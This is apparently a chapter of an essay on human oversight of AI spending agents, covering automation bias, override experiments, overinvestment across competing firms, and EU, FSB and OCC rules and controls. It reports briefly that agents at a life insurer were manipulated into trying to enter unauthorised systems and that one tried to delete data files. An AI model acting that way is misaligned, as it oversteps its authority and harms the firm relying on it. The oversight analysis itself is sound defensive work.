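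People can still review large capital projects properly. A firm might consider twenty new plants or warehouses in a year, and each takes so long to build that a week of study delays it very little. Review is harder when agents divide spending into thousands of small orders for things like stock, spare parts and computing time. Citrini's companies could also increase their AI spending this way, without anyone approving a plan to replace staff.

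### How well people catch a machine's mistakes

Even a reviewer with enough time may accept a bad suggestion because a machine made it, which psychologists call automation bias. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to assess breast scans alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the scans correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced rated 20% correctly and the most experienced about 46%. Most people who approve purchase orders have weaker evidence to check a suggestion against than these radiologists, who could see the scans.

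In the most recent figures on agents, which Anthropic reported in 2026, users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of the actions for which it asked permission. Someone who approves that many requests is likely to start reading them less closely. The rate doesn't prove that users were careless, though, since most of the actions may have been fine.

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic also found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. But experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching for problems. That may suit code, which a programmer can usually restore to an earlier version, but a signed contract for a warehouse is much harder to undo.

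Human overrides can improve on a model's decisions. Costello, Down and Mehta (2020), in *Machine + Man*, ran a randomised experiment on a platform that gives lenders an AI-based credit model. Lenders who received a slider for adjusting the model's recommendations departed from them more than other lenders did, and their lending performed better afterwards. These lenders chose when to intervene, which is easier than having to approve every decision.

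People can also notice a malfunction that nobody has told them about. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. The staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones. They had other information about each family, so they didn't depend on the score alone.

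In other cases, overrides make things worse. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) ran a field experiment at a car-parts retailer whose merchants could override software that recommended which products to stock. The overrides reduced profitability by nearly 6% overall, although they raised it for products whose sales were still growing.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools 106 experiments and helps to reconcile these results. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever was better alone. The combination tended to help when people were better at the task than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better.

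This is a problem for a firm that wants human approvers mainly for a slump. In ordinary years, the agent may well make better purchasing decisions than its reviewers, who learn that overruling it is usually a mistake. Then conditions change in ways the agent's data don't cover, as they did for car lenders in 2020. Khoei found that human underwriters coped better with that change. By then the reviewers may have lost the habit or the skill of disagreeing. The Financial Stability Board's final report lists deskilling among the risks of AI, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). A firm can keep its reviewers in practice by having them decide some cases before they see the agent's answer, but it has to pay for this in the years when they add little.

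### Sound decisions that add up to a bad one

Suppose every reviewer is careful, informed and free to refuse. A market will soon need five more plants, and agents at ten competing firms each propose to build one. Each plant costs 100 and would earn 12 a year forever if all its output sold, which gives an NPV of 20 at a 10% discount rate. All ten reviewers check the demand forecast, find it correct, and approve.

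With ten plants sharing demand for five, each sells half its output. If the yearly payment also halves, to 6, each plant's NPV is 60 − 100 = −40. Together the firms lose 400, whereas five plants would have gained them 100. The reviewers made no error about their own projects, but none knew how many plants the other nine firms were about to approve. Competition law generally forbids competitors from agreeing on who will build.

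*Waves in Ship Prices and Investment* (Greenwood and Hanson, 2015) found that shipping firms order too many ships when earnings are high, partly because they underestimate how much their competitors will expand. Ships bought in those booms then earn poor returns. AI agents could worsen this overinvestment if they all respond to the same forecast on the same day, or reduce it if they anticipate competitors better than shipowners do.

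The same thing can happen when firms sell assets or hold back money. In the payment ring, an approver at each firm would see a low balance and a customer who hasn't paid, and would sensibly agree with the agent that the firm should wait to pay its own bill. Each fund in August 2007 had a good reason to reduce its positions. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, the owners themselves approve the automation that leaves them all worse off.

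Approval can still help in such cases by causing delay, even if nobody refuses anything. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, crashes were rarer when agents traded at different times. Human approvers would also spread decisions out, since some would be in meetings or asleep, and the delay gives false news time to be corrected. But a delay of hours doesn't help with ten plants that take two years to build.

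The aggregate problem can also arise within a single firm. If 5,000 orders a day cost 2,000 each, the firm is spending 10 million a day, but a reviewer who sees only individual orders is never asked to approve that total. When Kimi K3 placed the same order for 21 products six times in AutoVend, each order may have looked like routine restocking by itself. The problem is easier to fix within a firm than between competitors, because someone inside the firm can add up the orders.

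### What the rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop it. The list of high-risk uses includes judging whether a person is creditworthy, but not approving corporate investment, managing a company's cash or trading shares. Article 14 therefore doesn't cover most of the decisions that matter for the demand brake. These duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone them to December 2027.

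EU data protection law already limits significant decisions about individuals made without human judgement. In a case decided by the EU's Court of Justice in December 2023, a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and its clients made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A firm therefore can't escape the law just by having an employee pass on what the software recommends. But the ruling protects only individuals, so a supplier that loses orders because of a customer's AI purchasing agent can't rely on it.

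In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies. He doubts that they work, because the evidence suggests people are bad at the oversight these policies require. He also thinks the promise of oversight makes it easier to adopt a faulty system and lets its owner blame the overseer when it fails. He proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using it and show evidence that the planned oversight works.

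Green writes about governments, but a company could apply the same test before letting an agent spend money. The evidence on overrides suggests that he is a little too pessimistic about people in general, since the hotline staff and the lenders with the slider improved on their models. His demand for evidence still holds, because nobody could have known in advance that the merchants at the car-parts retailer would do worse than their model.

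The Financial Stability Board published its final practices for banks and other financial firms on 15 October 2026. Firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask for human approval, and watch higher-risk uses more closely, according to *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune. The Board dropped the draft's advice to treat agents as "synthetic employees" and warned instead that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. The finance director in the earlier example illustrates the difference, because she understood what her instructions left out.

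The June draft had already suggested that firms could require one or two people to approve transactions above a set value, or keep agents from reaching payment systems directly, so that a person has to carry out each payment. It also suggested that staff who didn't help build the system could monitor it. One case study in the final report shows why such barriers matter. DIGIT reports that when a large life insurer tested its agents, people could manipulate them into trying to enter systems they weren't authorised to use, and one agent tried to delete data files.

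All 12 practices are voluntary. The law firm Skadden's *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) expected the draft to influence supervisors even though it created no new standard. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the U.S. Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, now raise AI in every routine examination. They ask how a bank structures human review and whether it can shut its systems down in an emergency, but they haven't required particular practices.

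In November, the OCC gave its examiners a framework for banks' use of AI, which it calls "super intelligence" in line with an executive order. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the framework distinguishes a human in the loop, who approves an action beforehand, from a human on the loop, who monitors actions and can intervene in practice. If a system made 5,000 decisions in an eight-hour day, a person on the loop would have to monitor about ten a minute. How closely people are involved can depend on a decision's consequences, whether the bank can reverse it, the system's autonomy and the number of decisions it makes.

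The framework ranks risk by what a system is allowed to do rather than by how sophisticated it is. OCC (2026) notes that a simple agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. By that standard, a basic reordering program deserves closer attention than an advanced research assistant. The OCC also discloses that it used AI to help prepare the framework and that a person reviewed, edited and approved the result.

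### Regulators and banks doubt that people can approve everything

In *Agents of change* (2026), a June speech, Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England said that relying on a human in the loop for every agent action is "unlikely to be realistic" and that firms may need more sophisticated governance and accountability. Alexander (2026) reports in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that, a month earlier, other officials at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board had suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more than having a human in the loop for every action.

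An executive who is accountable for an agent's total losses has a reason to look at totals, unlike an employee clicking through orders. But being accountable doesn't give the executive any more information. Accountability also doesn't extend beyond the firm, so all ten executives in the plant example could be fully accountable to their shareholders and still approve ten plants between them.

GFMA (2026), an alliance of trade associations for banks and other financial firms, asked the Financial Stability Board in July to avoid wording that could require human oversight in every case. For low-risk uses, it prefers automated controls, alerts, independent tests and comparisons with other models to manual steps that add no value. Its members have a financial interest in fewer reviews, but the arithmetic above supports their position for small decisions. The final practices still call for supervision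 in proportion to risk, with more of it where agents take risky actions.

GFMA also lists risks that arise across firms: correlated model failures in a crisis, herding by similar systems, and procyclicality, in which lending and investment expand in booms and shrink in slumps. It describes the firm-level practices as a foundation for judging whether these risks are serious. It also argues that authorities, rather than individual firms, should deal with the dependence of many firms on a few AI providers. Banks would naturally prefer that arrangement, but it is also hard to see how one bank could deal with this dependence itself.

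### Controls that slow investment when sales fall

Some controls require far fewer human decisions than approving every transaction, but they don't all respond to weak demand.

| Control | What people decide | What happens when sales fall |
|---|---|---|
| Approving budgets | Total spending for a period | Spending can fall at the next review |
| Escalation by size | Large orders | Small orders continue |
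| Escalation by novelty | Unusual orders | Familiar orders continue |
| Escalation when sales miss the forecast | Whether to keep buying | A person reconsiders soon after the fall |
| Random sampling | Whether the agent is working properly | Reviewers may notice, but most orders go ahead |
| Automatic halt | The threshold, in advance | Buying stops if sales set the threshold |
| Supervision across firms | Market-wide limits and warnings | A supervisor may see that too many firms are building |

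Approving a budget lets one person make a few careful decisions instead of 5,000 hurried ones, but if that person reviews the budget too rarely, the agent can keep overspending after sales fall. In the accelerator example, a firm normally invests 20 a year but should invest only 10 after its sales fall from 100 to 95. Suppose its agent spends evenly through the year, and sales fall just after the year begins. If someone reviews the budget after three months, the agent has spent 5 and can spread the other 5 over the remaining nine months. If the first review comes after six months, the agent has spent all 10 and must stop investing for the rest of the year. With only a yearly review, it spends the full 20. The budget also has to count orders the agent has signed but not yet paid for, or the money will already be committed by the time of a quarterly review.

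The most familiar control is to require human approval for purchases above a set amount, as companies have long done with junior staff. An agent can get around this limit unintentionally. If the limit is 50,000, it can place 40 orders of 49,000, almost 2 million in total, without human review. Applying the limit to the agent's total commitments to a supplier or project closes that gap.

Asking people to check unusual orders makes sense for catching fraud, which often looks unusual, but it works poorly in a slump. The harmful order is then often one the firm has placed every week for years and hasn't adjusted as its customers changed. The agent therefore needs to escalate when conditions are unusual, for example when sales fall 10% below forecast, even if the order is routine. The Financial Stability Board's risk-based triggers could include such a condition, but they don't require it.

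A halt triggered by a drop in sales would work even if no reviewer were awake, and it can stop an agent that repeats an order. But like the demand-linked limits, it can't distinguish a brief dip from a lasting decline. A person who receives the alert may not know either, but she can call the customers. A reasonable compromise is to halt new commitments automatically and let a person restart them, so that the agent doesn't keep spending when no one responds.

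A second AI system could also check the first and alert people when it finds a problem, which the June draft calls "AI-in-the-loop". If the agent makes 50 faulty decisions a day and the checker misses a tenth of them, five get through, but 25 get through if the checker misses half because it shares the agent's blind spots. Buying the checker from another supplier may not help much, because Ross and colleagues found that different companies' models are similar. A simple program that compares orders with recent sales might be a better check, because it is unlikely to go wrong in the same way as a language model.

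A single firm comes closest to restoring the demand brake when a person approves the agent's budget frequently and gets an alert if sales are weak. That person, who has current sales figures, again decides how much to spend, while the agent chooses suppliers and quantities within that total. The person must still be willing to cut spending, and executives at the largest technology firms were not willing to do so during the sell-offs of late 2026.

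None of this solves the problem of the ten plants, because that takes someone who can see across firms. Breeden describes how central banks might do this in finance. They could combine many kinds of data to simulate how participants in the financial system affect one another, and run stress exercises in rounds, so that participants respond to what others have just done. She also raises the possibility of market-wide kill switches, like circuit breakers, for use if faulty AI models cause a meltdown. These are proposals and early experiments, including Project Logos.

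Supervisors of this kind watch banks, funds and payment systems. No equivalent body adds up the factories or data centres that agents plan to order, and in most countries no such body could tell a manufacturer to build fewer. A public register of planned capacity would at least show each approver the total. A reviewer who saw ten plants planned for a market that needs five would know that her firm's plant might lose 40. She might still approve it in the hope that five competitors would withdraw. A bank asked to finance four of the ten plants has a stronger reason to refuse, since it would lose money on its own loans, and it can compare the four applications without anyone's permission.
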